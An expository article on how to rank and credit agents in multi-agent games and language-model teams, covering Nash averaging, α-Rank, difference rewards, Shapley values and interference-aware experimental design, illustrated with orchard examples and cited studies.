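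Nash averaging as described also requires a two-player zero-sum game, and the prisoner's dilemma isn't zero-sum. An evaluator could make it zero-sum by recording only the margin between the players, but that would hide why tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments. Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match without errors, because it defects only after the opponent has. It won by earning many points in matches where its opponents also earned many.

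### Simulated evolution and simulated games

*α-Rank* (2019) introduced a method of the same name for games with any number of players, including games that are not zero-sum. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) explains that Nash equilibria are hard to compute in such games and that there may be many to choose from.

The method imagines a population of identical agents for each seat in the game. Now and then, a mutant appears that uses a different strategy from the field. The mutant either dies out or takes over its population, with a probability given in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025):

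chance of taking over = (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−αmd))

Here d is the mutant's payoff advantage, m is the population size and α sets how strongly evolution favours higher payoffs. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a mutant with an advantage of 1 takes over about 9.6% of the time, and one with a disadvantage of 1 about 0.07%. An agent's score is the long-run share of time that its strategy controls the population. Rock, paper and scissors each score a third, which is correct because they form a cycle with no best player.

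Copies can still affect the result. When the second rock player is included and selection is very strong, better mutants almost always take over and worse ones almost never do. A scissors population is vulnerable to both rocks, while a rock or paper population has only one serious rival. Scissors therefore loses control twice as fast. In the long run, paper holds control 40% of the time, and scissors and each of the rocks hold it 20% of the time, so paper comes first, as it did with plain averages.

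Both methods belong to a broader approach called empirical game-theoretic analysis. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of its use, in areas from auctions to cyber-security. Researchers use it when a game is too complicated to write down and solve. They choose a limited set of strategies, run simulations to estimate the payoffs for each combination, and analyse the resulting table as a smaller game. The conclusions hold for the original game only if the estimates are accurate and the chosen strategies include the ones that matter.

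### Rankings of language models

On many language-model leaderboards, people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The models don't interact, so a rival can't change a model's answer, but it can still change the model's rating. Adding close relatives of one model to the field can raise the ratings of models that usually beat it and lower the ratings of models that usually lose to it.

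*Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that prompts can be redundant too, since many test overlapping skills. If a rating method ignores copies, an evaluator can include all the available models and prompts without first removing near-duplicates. Unlike earlier attempts to extend Nash averaging beyond two-player zero-sum games, deviation ratings are guaranteed to ignore copies, so they can handle the duplicates that affected α-Rank in the example above.

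A cycle between language models may come from mixing different kinds of prompt. Suppose people rank three models A > B > C on programming, B > C > A on mathematics and C > A > B on writing. If each subject supplies a third of the prompts, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts. The overall results form a cycle, although each subject has a clear order.

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) presents NashEval, a method that estimates a separate match-up table for each context and finds equilibrium weights for it. In this example, NashEval could put all the weight on A for programming and on C for writing. The researchers tested it on artificial data, where they knew the true tables, and on RouterBench, a benchmark for choosing which language model should answer a prompt. They had only approximate tables to check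 against for RouterBench, so the artificial tests are better evidence that the method finds the right weights.

### The field is still whoever entered

Even when a rating method ignores copies, a new entrant that isn't a copy can change how the existing agents rank. Some people play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. If a well player joins the original three, paper, scissors and the well form a new cycle and share the Nash weight equally. Rock gets none, and its score falls from 0 to −1/3, which moves it from joint first to last even though it plays exactly as before.

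A defender of this approach can reply that the ranking should change, because the new entrant revealed a weakness in rock. This argument is good if agents will meet such an opponent in use, but weaker if the opponent entered only because one team happened to build it. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that their method is only as good as its data and recommend using it with a diverse range of agents.

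Developers can also prepare agents for a known field. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, and all the trained strategies then won standard tournaments against that collection. This shows that training can produce very strong players for a given field, but it is weaker evidence of how they would do against other opponents.

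The number of possible matchups rises quickly with the number of entrants and the number of players per game. A field of 43 agents has 903 pairings, which is manageable for rock-paper-scissors but time-consuming for language models that take hours over a task. In a seven-player game such as *Agent Island*, the same field could form about 32 million different groups. Evaluators can test only a sample of these groups, and pairwise results can't substitute for the untested ones if a third player changes who comes out ahead, as in the poker example.

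For two-player games, publishing the whole match-up table avoids much of the argument about weights, because readers can apply their own or look up the opponents they care about. The table helps less when a team shares one reward, because all its members get the same result in every session. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to change who is on the team and see how the team's reward changes.

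## Scoring each agent by its contribution

An evaluator can score an agent by how much the team gains from having it, which is mainly what people want to know when deciding whether to add it. This score works even when agents pool their rewards, because the evaluator needs only the team's total.

The gain is hard to measure because it compares the actual session with one that never took place. An evaluator has to run or estimate that session and decide what, if anything, replaces the missing agent.

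### Difference rewards

The simplest measure is the difference reward:

D_i = G(all agents) − G(all agents, with i removed or replaced by a default)

G is the group's total return. In the larger orchard, where the apples never run out, removing A lowers the total from 120 to 60, so A's difference reward is 60, which equals its own harvest.

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), explained why such a reward helps a large group of agents learn. They called it the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would be like without him. They wanted each agent's reward to be factored, meaning that an action that raises it also raises the group's reward, and to have low opacity, meaning that it depends little on what the other agents do.

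A reward is factored if an agent can raise it only by doing something that also raises the group's total. The difference reward is factored because its second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so if i changes its action and D_i rises by 5, G rises by 5 too. An agent's own harvest in Commons Harvest isn't factored, since the agent can increase its harvest by stripping a patch while the total falls.

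Opacity is how much an agent's reward depends on the other agents' actions compared with its own. Wolpert and Tumer compare an opaque reward to stock options, which reward employees for helping the company, though in a large company nobody can see how their own work affects the share price. A shared reward has the same problem. The difference reward is less opaque because much of what the others do affects both terms and cancels out. If B gets lucky in the larger orchard and picks 10 extra apples, the group's total rises by 10 with or without A, so A's difference reward stays at 60.

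Wolpert and Tumer tested these ideas in a game where each player chooses which of seven nights to go to a bar, and a night is enjoyable only if neither too few nor too many people come. A player that joins an overcrowded night lowers the total reward and gets a negative difference reward. They compared three defaults: the player stays at home, goes every night, or attends each night as an equal fraction of a person, which represents its average choice.

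All three defaults give factored rewards, but players learned better with some than with others. When each player chose one night, the average default quickly led to the best possible total, and staying at home led to a fairly good one. Going every night worked badly. It caught up only when players had to choose six of the seven nights, which made that default almost the same as the average one.

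### The aristocrat utility and COMA

The average default approximates a measure that Wolpert and Tumer call the aristocrat utility:

AU_i = G(all agents) − the average of G over the actions that i might have taken

The other agents' actions stay fixed, and each of agent i's possible actions counts in proportion to how likely i was to choose it. Under mild approximations, this is the difference reward with the lowest opacity.

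Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested the aristocrat utility on the problem of choosing a set of faulty measuring devices whose errors cancel out. Each device had its own agent, which decided whether to include it. With 100 agents, those that learned from the aristocrat utility did best, and those that learned from the shared result had trouble learning at all. With 1,000 agents, the aristocrat utility beat a simple search by a factor of up to twenty.

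The aristocrat utility is good for training but can't serve as an agent's final score, because it compares each action with the agent's own habits, so every agent averages zero. Suppose turning left earns the team 10 and turning right earns it 4. If an agent does each half the time, the team averages 7, so a left turn scores +3, a right turn scores −3, and the agent averages zero. An expert that always turns left also gets zero, because its usual result is already 10. An evaluator could fix this by giving left and right equal weight for every agent. The expert would then score 3, but this would measure it against an agent that acts at random.

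The best-known version in deep learning is COMA, introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017). Calculating difference rewards directly takes an extra simulation for every agent, so COMA instead trains a neural network, called a critic, to estimate the future reward for any combination of actions. The critic can estimate the results of all of one agent's possible actions at once, with the other agents' actions fixed. The agents need it only during training. In small StarCraft battles, COMA did significantly better than other methods of the same type. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes it as very influential but not widely used, because newer methods tend to outperform it.

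COMA avoids choosing a default, but it depends on the critic's estimates for actions that the agent didn't take. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) notes that COMA assumes the agent chooses from a limited list of actions and has tried each one often enough. Continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle, have no such list, so researchers are still working on how to learn a suitable default.

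### The Shapley value

Difference rewards fail in the small orchard with 60 apples. A alone picks all 60, B alone picks 40, and C alone picks 20. Any two or more agents together pick all 60. If an evaluator removes any one agent from the full team, the other two still pick all 60, so all three difference rewards are zero, even though no apples would be picked without the agents.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with this by also considering smaller groups. It treats the agents as joining the team one at a time and credits each with the increase in the total when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of its increases over every possible order.

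| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 30 | 20 | 10 |

For a team of N agents, the formula is

φ_i = the sum, over every group S without i, of [|S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [G(S with i) − G(S)]

|S| is the number of agents in S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

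The Shapley value is the only scoring rule with the following four properties. The agents' values add up to the team's total. Interchangeable agents get equal values, and an agent that never changes any group's total gets zero. If the agents do two tasks, an agent's value for both is the sum of its values for each.

The Shapley values of 30, 20 and 10 happen to match what the agents pick when all three share the orchard, but Shapley values and harvests can differ. If D, which picks 4 apples a minute, replaces C, the harvests are about 27 for D, 20 for A and 13 for B, while the Shapley values are about 23 for both D and A and 13 for B. D and A have equal values, even though D picks faster, because either can clear the orchard alone, so replacing one with the other never changes a group's total.

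### Three answers for one team

There are now three ways to score the agents in the small orchard.

| Method | A | B | C | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the full team | 0 | 0 | 0 | What would the group lose if this agent left and the others stayed? |
| Shapley value | 30 | 20 | 10 | What is a fair share of the total, if no agent has a claim to have been there first? |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | What does each agent get if the group ignores who did the work? |

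The answers differ because the agents can do one another's work. Removing an agent measures what it adds when it joins last, after the others can already pick everything. A solo score measures what it adds when it joins first, which gives 60, 40 and 20. The Shapley value averages what an agent adds over all the orders in which the agents could join. Equal shares don't depend on the agents' abilities.

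The three zeros mean that an owner could remove any one agent without losing apples, but not that it could remove all three. Once A has left, removing B would lose 40 apples and removing C would lose 20.

Scoring agents by removal can also give them too much credit. Suppose a planner and a programmer score nothing alone but earn 10 points together. Removing either one loses all 10 points, so their difference rewards add up to 20, while their Shapley values are 5 each and add up to 10.

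### The cost of checking every group

To calculate exact Shapley values for N agents, an evaluator needs the total score for all 2^N possible groups, which is 8 groups for three agents, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Each group may also need many sessions to average out luck. Removing one agent at a time from the full team requires only N + 1 groups, or 21 for a team of twenty.

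Evaluators can reduce the work by sampling some of the orders at random. In the orchard, A adds between 0 and 60 apples depending on the order, with a standard deviation of about 25. If an agent's contribution in a large team varied as much, 100 sampled orders would give a standard error of 2.5 apples. That would usually be enough to distinguish a contribution of 30 apples from one of 20, but not from one of 28.

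Another way to reduce the number of groups is to skip those that can't finish the task. *HiveMind* (2025) does this for teams of language models in which some agents need others' output. In a seven-agent team, it reduced the number of groups from 128 to 49. The values were still exact, because a group that can't produce an answer is worth zero.

Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, scored each agent by removing it from the full team, as a substitute for the Shapley value. They found that the two measures were closely related in sets of three to eight language models. Removal from the full team is one of the comparisons that the Shapley value averages, with a weight of 1/N for a team of N agents. The two measures can still disagree, as they do in the orchard example, and removal is least reliable when several agents can do the same job.

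Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, proposed a measure called Agent Importance that needs less computation. At every step, the evaluator copies the simulator once for each agent and makes that agent do nothing in its copy. The resulting drop in the team's reward is the agent's contribution for that step, which the evaluator averages over all steps.

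They tested the measure with teams of four in a foraging game and a robot warehouse. Its correlations with the Shapley value, and with individual rewards that the agents never saw, were about 0.98 or higher. In a simpler foraging test with agents of strength 1, 2 and 3, it ranked the agents correctly. It was also much faster than calculating the Shapley value, which took about two hours for a single step with 20 agents.

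However, both measures in this comparison look only one step ahead. In the small orchard, if A does nothing for a minute, the team picks 3 fewer apples in that minute. Adding these losses over the session gives A 30, B 20 and C 10, whereas removing each agent for the whole session gives them all zero. The results differ because the other agents would pick A's apples later, but the copy stops before they can. A player that cleans the river in Clean Up would likewise get little credit, because the extra berries grow later. Mahjoub and colleagues also note that an agent that does nothing can still stand in another's way.

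### Removing a member from a conversation

A language model can't simply vanish halfway through a conversation, because the others have already replied to it. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose replaying the transcript:

1. Keep the original conversation up to the removed agent's first turn.
2. From then on, let the remaining agents write new messages, with fixed random seeds.
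3. In the removed agent's turns, insert nothing or the output of a fixed default model.
4. Score the team's final answer.

An evaluator can estimate each agent's Shapley value by comparing the scores of different groups with and without that agent. For example, a team might have a planner, an agent that queries a database and an analyst. If the team fails completely, there is no reward to divide, so the evaluator can instead look for the first message that put the work off track. Later messages can still earn credit, since another agent may have tried to repair the mistake.

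Yang and colleagues' proposal is purely theoretical. They argue an agent that duplicates another's work gets almost no credit. This is true if the agent can only repeat what the other has written. But if two agents could each do the whole job alone, each gets half the credit under the Shapley value, even though the team needs only one of them.

Reruns are also expensive, and each one may send the conversation in a new direction. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) avoids reruns by analysing a single transcript. A language model traces each scored part of the answer back to the agents that introduced, kept or changed the information. The method then works out which sets of agents were enough to support that part, and calculates Shapley values from those sets.

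They tested it on a team of three agents answering medical questions. It used 85.7% fewer model calls than running every group, as expected from one run instead of seven. Its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.814 with the full calculation, which is good agreement for so few calls, but the test used a workflow that met the method's assumptions. In more complicated workflows, Jiang and colleagues found agents that contributed little to the answer but could do great damage if they failed. A transcript also can't show what the other agents would have written if one had been absent.

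### Agents that act in turn

Many language-model teams work in a fixed order, so an early agent affects the result partly through what later agents do. Deshmukh, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, extend the aristocrat utility to such teams. They define the credit of agent k as

credit_k = the expected reward given all actions up to and including k's − the expected reward given only the actions before k's

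Suppose a team of three succeeds half the time. A good plan raises its chance of success to 70%, so the planner gets +20 points. The programmer then makes a mistake that lowers the chance to 40% and gets −30. The tester fixes the mistake and the team succeeds, so the tester gets +60. The credits add up to 50 points, which is the final 100% minus the initial 50%.

To estimate the credits, Deshmukh and colleagues assume that the team's reward is a sum of separate parts, one for each agent's action. They fit these parts to past sessions by regression, then simulate how the later agents would respond to each action.

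They tested the method only on artificial one-round problems with known true credits. With 16 agents and a reward that was a sum of separate parts, its average squared error was about half that of a replay method and a thirtieth of that from giving every agent the shared reward. With four agents, the error rose from 0.03 to 0.92 as interactions between pairs of agents came to account for half the variation in reward. The method was still the most accurate of the four they compared.

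They also used the credits to train teams. The table shows how far each method fell short of the best possible reward during training, so lower is better.

| Agents | CAPO | Shared reward | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.116 | 0.244 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.119 | 0.263 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.125 | 0.273 |

The shared reward worked best for two agents, and CAPO worked best for six or more. Replay did badly partly because each replay used up some of the fixed budget of trials. These figures show that the method works when its assumptions roughly hold, but they don't show that it can divide credit in a real conversation, because Deshmukh and colleagues leave tests on language-model teams to later work.

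### Regression on who was present

Regression can also estimate contributions from ordinary sessions, without replays or simulations. Basketball analysts use it to calculate adjusted plus-minus. A player's raw plus-minus is the points his team scored minus the points it conceded while he was on court, so an average player looks good if he usually plays beside a star. To correct for this, analysts split the games into stretches without substitutions and record the players and the margin in each one. They then use regression to find the player values that best predict all the margins.

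For a team of agents, the equation is

G = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + ... + b_N x_N + error

where x_i is 1 if agent i was present and 0 if it wasn't, and b_i is its estimated contribution. In the larger orchard, A and B pick 100 apples, A and C pick 80, and B and C pick 60. These three results are enough to recover 60 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C, even if nobody counts who picked what.

The method needs varied line-ups. If B and C always play together, we can only estimate their combined value, 60. Many analysts use ridge regression, which pulls uncertain values towards zero. It would give B and C about 30 each, but the equal split would come from ridge regression, not the data.

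The evaluator should also choose the line-ups at random. Saving the strongest agents for the hardest tasks would make them look worse than they are, just as a coach makes the best players look worse by sending them on in the hardest moments.

Even varied line-ups don't help if a group's total isn't the sum of its agents' individual contributions. In the small orchard, every pair picks 60 apples, so a regression on the three pairs gives each agent 30. If the evaluator instead runs all eight groups equally often, including the empty one, and adds a constant to the equation, the values become 30, 20 and 10. The estimates therefore depend on which line-ups the evaluator runs. The second equation also predicts that the full team will pick 75 apples, but the orchard has only 60.

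### The choice of default

Ben-Gal and Tong point out that an evaluator can remove an agent only if the rest of the system still runs, as it does when a router can choose among the remaining agents. Otherwise the evaluator needs a default to put in the agent's place, and *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) warns that the choice of default "can be problematic".

The choice of default can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a harvester adds 40 berries to a team compared with an empty seat, and a cleaner adds 30. If the default is instead a simple robot that can only pick berries, the robot adds 30 in the harvester's seat, so the harvester's contribution falls to 10. The robot adds only 5 in the cleaner's seat, because few berries grow beside a dirty river, so the cleaner's contribution falls to 25. The cleaner now ranks above the harvester, though both behave as before.

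A default also changes how much credit there is to divide. If a team solves 80% of its tasks and a team of only defaults would solve 50%, the Shapley values add up to 30 percentage points, not 80.

In training, the default may not matter. Feng and colleagues trained a language model in a team of fixed models by comparing several attempts at the same question. The team's score without the model is the same for every attempt and cancels out in the comparison, so they could train on the team's result alone. Models trained this way had the best team score in 21 of 24 tests against five alternatives. An evaluator measuring the size of a contribution still needs the score without the model.

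It does cancel out when two agents are candidates for the same seat. If T stands for the rest of the team, then

[G(T, A) − G(T, default)] − [G(T, B) − G(T, default)] = G(T, A) − G(T, B)

Stone and colleagues proposed this swap for testing teammates. The choice of default matters when an evaluator compares agents in different seats or reports one agent's contribution as a standalone figure.

### Contribution depends on the team

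A more basic objection is that an agent's contribution depends on its teammates, so it isn't a fixed ability. In the small orchard, B's Shapley value is 40 in a team with C and 20 in a team with A. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that when agents interact, no single number per agent can account for the value of every group. A comparison between one agent's contribution in a strong team and another's in a weak team is therefore confounded, just as it would be with ordinary scores.

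*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) tests language-model agents of different sizes that propose strategies, vote on one another's proposals and can share a memory of past work. The researchers calculated Shapley values by removing each agent from all of these roles. The values depended on how the team worked. When the researchers added the shared memory, the largest agent's value consistently fell, while the smaller agents' values generally rose.

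Defenders of contribution scores can reply that this is what a buyer needs to know. A buyer whose team already includes A gains nothing by adding B to the small orchard, however good B is elsewhere. The argument is strong when the team is known and stable. If the team keeps changing, an evaluator can average an agent's contribution over many teams drawn from a stated pool, but someone has to choose the pool, as with any background population.

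## Treating the whole session as one observation

An agent's contribution depends on its team, just as its score alongside a background population depends on that population. Some evaluators therefore score the whole group instead of trying to isolate one agent, and count each session as one observation however many agents took part. Their argument comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions.

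### The no-interference assumption

When researchers test a drug, they usually give it to a random half of the patients and compare the two halves. The comparison estimates the effect of everyone taking the drug instead of nobody, but only if there is no interference between patients.

Interference can give an agent a different expected score in every possible line-up. A session with eight seats, each filled by one of two versions, has 2^8 = 256 line-ups, so an agent could have 256 expected scores instead of the two it would have without interference, one per version.

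Researchers make the problem manageable by assuming that people affect only others in their own group. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls this weaker condition partial interference. In agent evaluation, each session is a group. Vaccine researchers can't stop people from visiting the next village, but evaluators can usually meet the condition by ensuring that nothing carries over from one session to another.

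### An upgrade that gains nothing

Suppose B is the current version of a picking agent and A is the new one. The evaluator puts one of each in the small orchard with 60 apples. A picks 36 and B picks 24, so the upgrade looks 50% better. The owner then replaces every B with an A.

| Session | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and B | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| A and B | 36 | 24 | 60 |
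| A and A | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The owner gains nothing by using only A agents. A did well in the test because it took apples that B would otherwise have picked, and when every agent is an A, there are no slower agents to take them from.

In the larger orchard with 200 apples, the same test gives A 60 and B 40, which is also a 50% lead. Here, though, replacing two Bs with two As does raise the total, from 80 apples to 120. The ratio of the scores in a mixed session therefore doesn't predict what a full replacement would achieve.

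### Direct, indirect, total and overall effects

In 2008, Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four effects that separate these possibilities. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), a review, counts their paper among those that began the serious study of interference, and lists reinforcement learning with interacting agents as an area where it arises. Hudgens and Halloran had vaccines in mind, but their definitions also apply here if we replace "vaccinated" with "upgraded from B to A".

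| Effect | Comparison | 60 apples | 200 apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A against B, both in the mixed session | 36 − 24 = +12 | 60 − 40 = +20 |
| Indirect | B in the mixed session against B in the all-B session | 24 − 30 = −6 | 40 − 40 = 0 |
| Total | A in the mixed session against B in the all-B session | 36 − 30 = +6 | 60 − 40 = +20 |
| Overall | The average agent in the mixed session against the average agent in the all-B session | 30 − 30 = 0 | 50 − 40 = +10 |

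The total effect is always the sum of the direct and indirect effects. In the small orchard, 12 − 6 = 6.

People in different positions care about different effects. Someone who owns the whole orchard needs to know the overall effect, which is zero. Someone who owns one of the two agents needs to know the total effect, and a neighbour who hasn't upgraded will notice the indirect effect.

These interests can conflict. If the two Bs have different owners, each owner gains 6 apples by upgrading to A, whatever the other does. The upgrade raises an agent's score from 30 to 36 beside a B, and from 24 to 30 beside an A. If both owners upgrade, each agent scores 30 again, and both owners have paid for the new version.

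### Randomising sessions, then agents

A mixed session on its own reveals only the direct effect. To estimate all four, an evaluator can use a two-stage design:

1. Choose a few mixes, such as all B, half A and half B, and all A.
2. Assign each session to one of the mixes at random.
3. Within each mixed session, choose at random which seats get A.
4. Average the scores of the As and the Bs in each session, then compare sessions.

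Randomising which agent gets which seat within a session matters because seats may differ. If one seat is nearer the trees and agent A always gets it, the estimated direct effect includes the seat's advantage.

*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, used this design. The researchers randomly assigned each village a dosage, meaning the share of its households that would receive the programme, and then chose those households at random. They expected a family's behaviour to depend partly on how many of its neighbours were taking part.

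According to *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program*, researchers rarely conduct such trials and can rarely justify them. The design suits agents better, because an evaluator with enough computing time can start as many new sessions as needed, whereas a country has a fixed number of villages.

A simpler option is cluster randomisation, in which every agent in a session gets the same version, either A or B. The difference between the A sessions and the B sessions is the effect of replacing every agent. This is enough for the owner of the orchard, but it can't show what happens to an agent that stays on the old version when the others are replaced.

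### How large the bias can be

The best measurement of the error comes from Airbnb, where Holtz, Lobel and colleagues ran the same pricing experiment in two ways at once (*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, 2025). The experiment covered 2.6 million listings. For six days in March 2019, guests paid higher booking fees on some listings and lower fees on others.

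The researchers sorted the listings into clusters of up to 1,000, grouping those that guests tended to view in the same search. In a random quarter of the clusters, they set the fee separately for each listing. In the rest, they gave every listing in a cluster the same fee level.

| Unit of randomisation | Estimated effect of higher fees on bookings per listing |
|---|---|
| Individual listing | −0.345 |
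| Cluster | −0.277 |

The individual design exaggerated the loss. A guest who saw a more expensive listing beside a cheaper one could switch, and the experiment recorded a booking lost in one group and gained in the other. If all fees had risen together, some of that switching would not have happened. Holtz and colleagues attribute 19.76% of the individual estimate to interference, plus or minus about 9 percentage points. They treat this as a minimum because some competing listings were in different clusters.

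The bias appeared larger where guests were scarce (about 29%) than where they were plentiful (about 12%), as one would expect if listings compete for guests as agents compete for apples, but the difference was not statistically significant. The bias can also be larger than a fifth. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier work on online marketplaces in which simple experiments could overstate an effect by up to 100%, and in the small orchard all of A's lead is bias.

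Testing upgraded and ordinary agents in the same session overstates the upgrade's benefit when the agents compete, and understates it when the upgraded agent helps the others. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. They randomised by group, so all three players in a game had access to the same kind of AI help. Groups gained significantly more only when the help was a "delegate" that could trade on a player's behalf.

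The delegates made better offers than people did, and other players could accept those offers. Players without AI help earned 21.6% more when a counterpart used a delegate. An evaluator who compared assisted with unassisted players in the same game would have understated the delegate's benefit, because this gain raised the unassisted players' earnings. The 21.6% figure is less reliable than the comparison between groups, because players chose when to delegate.

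### How many observations a session is worth

Agents in the same session may all get an easy map, follow the same bad suggestion, or pick up one agent's habit of cheating. Their scores then tend to rise and fall together, so eight scores from one session provide less information than eight scores from separate sessions.

The standard correction uses m, the number of agents per session, and r, the correlation between the scores of two agents in the same session. If each score has variance σ², the average score of a session has variance

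(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

Without the correlation, the variance of the mean would be σ²/m. Counting agents separately therefore overstates the evidence by the factor in brackets, which statisticians call the design effect.

Ten sessions of eight agents give 80 scores. If the correlation between scores in the same session is r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the 80 scores are equivalent to 80/4.5, or about 18, independent observations. An error bar based on 80 independent observations would be less than half as wide as it should be. If r = 1, all eight agents in a session always get the same score, as they do under fully pooled rewards, and the 80 scores are equivalent to only 10 independent observations.

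Putting more agents in each session soon adds little precision. If scores within a session have a correlation of r = 0.5, ten sessions of 100 agents give as much information as 19.8 independent observations. Ten sessions of any size can't give more than 20, so an evaluator who needs more precision has to run more sessions.

The correlation can also be negative. When two agents divide a fixed 60 apples, every extra apple one gets leaves one fewer for the other, so their average is always 30. The average score of a session is then more precise than an average of the same number of independent scores.

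The correction applies when an evaluator compares one set of sessions with another. If the evaluator instead subtracts B's score from A's within the same session, a positive correlation between the scores makes the difference less noisy, because the luck they share cancels out. The evaluator should still count each session's difference as one observation.

### Copies of one model

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether copies of a language model remain interchangeable after they have talked to one another. Each session had eight copies of one Qwen3 model with the same instructions and settings. In one scenario the copies had to divide a $10 million community grant among five areas, and in the other a $5 million budget for helping a company's workforce adapt to AI.

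In the main conditions, half the agents received a private brief that favoured some areas, and the other half received a brief that favoured others. What happened next varied:

- **Conversation.** The agents talked in pairs for 30 rounds, always with agents that had the same brief.
- **Solo writing.** Each agent reasoned privately about the budget for 30 rounds, with the same number of calls to the model and no partner.
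- **Brief only.** Nothing happened between the two measurements.

Every agent answered a ten-question personality test, unrelated to budgets, before and after the session. The test scores each of five traits from 1 to 5, and an agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its five scores.

| Comparison of average drift | Community grant | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation against brief only | +0.917 (p = 0.0008) | +0.912 (p = 0.0039) |
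| Solo writing against brief only | +0.688 (p = 0.016) | +0.713 (p = 0.008) |
| Conversation against solo writing | +0.230 (p = 0.14) | +0.200 (p = 0.39) |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the condition had no effect. The top row shows a clear but small change, about 0.18 points per trait. Solo writing reproduced about three quarters of it, and the rest could easily be chance. Most of the drift therefore seems to come from producing and rereading a lot of text about the budget, which an agent can do alone. The experiment is good evidence that a long session changes these agents, but weak evidence that the other agents cause the change. Zheng and colleagues also measured questionnaire answers rather than task performance, and did so immediately afterwards, so they don't know whether the drift lasts.

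The grant scenario is a good example of counting by session. It had eight conversation sessions and five brief-only sessions, and each session contributed one average. There are 1,287 ways to label eight of thirteen sessions as conversations. The actual labels gave the most extreme difference, because every conversation session had drifted more than every brief-only session, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or about 0.0008.

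Zheng and colleagues had previously analysed the same data with agents as the unit, which gave a p-value below one in ten million for this comparison. In the workforce scenario, the choice of unit affected whether one result passed the usual 0.05 threshold. Agents with briefs and conversation drifted more than agents with neither, with p = 0.002 when the researchers counted agents and 0.0545 when they counted sessions. The two tests also differ in other ways, and only three sessions had neither brief nor conversation, but counting agents made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

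The correlations within sessions were small, however, ranging from −0.079 to 0.129. At the highest value, 40 agents provide as much information as 21 independent observations, and at the lowest, no information is lost. Conversation can't have caused the highest value, because it came from a brief-only condition in which the agents had never spoken to one another. With only five sessions, it may be due to chance.

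Both findings can be true, because conversation can move every agent by a similar amount without making agents in one session more alike than agents in different sessions. The drift in the table is a change in the average, while the sample-size correction depends on resemblance within a session, and the experiment found clear evidence only of the change in the average. Counting sessions is still the cautious choice, since an estimate of r from a handful of sessions is too imprecise to justify treating the agents as independent.

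### The same agents, grouped differently

A second experiment is better evidence that groups can perform differently even when their members behave the same individually. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each language-model agent one computing job and let it choose between two simulated servers. The larger server, which had just recovered from an outage, could finish six jobs in a round, and the smaller could finish two.

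In the part that matters here, nine agents had one round left. They chose at the same moment and couldn't communicate. If m agents choose the large server and b choose the small one, the group completes

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

jobs. The best possible result is eight. If all nine choose the large server, they complete six, and the small one stands idle.

All nine agents in each group saw the same record of a successful job on the large server. The researchers then added a number to each agent's instructions without saying what it was for. They used 24 numbers, nine times each, and arranged them in two ways. In one arrangement, all nine agents in a group had the same number, and in the other, each had a different number. Both arrangements used the same 216 prompts, so only the grouping changed.

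| Model | Grouping | Agents choosing the large server | Jobs completed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Same number | 160 of 216 | 5.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Different numbers | 158 of 216 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Same number | 142 of 216 | 5.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Different numbers | 144 of 216 | 7.25 |

An evaluator who pooled the individual choices would see almost no difference between the groupings, but with different numbers, the groups completed about 42% more jobs in one model and 32% more in the other.

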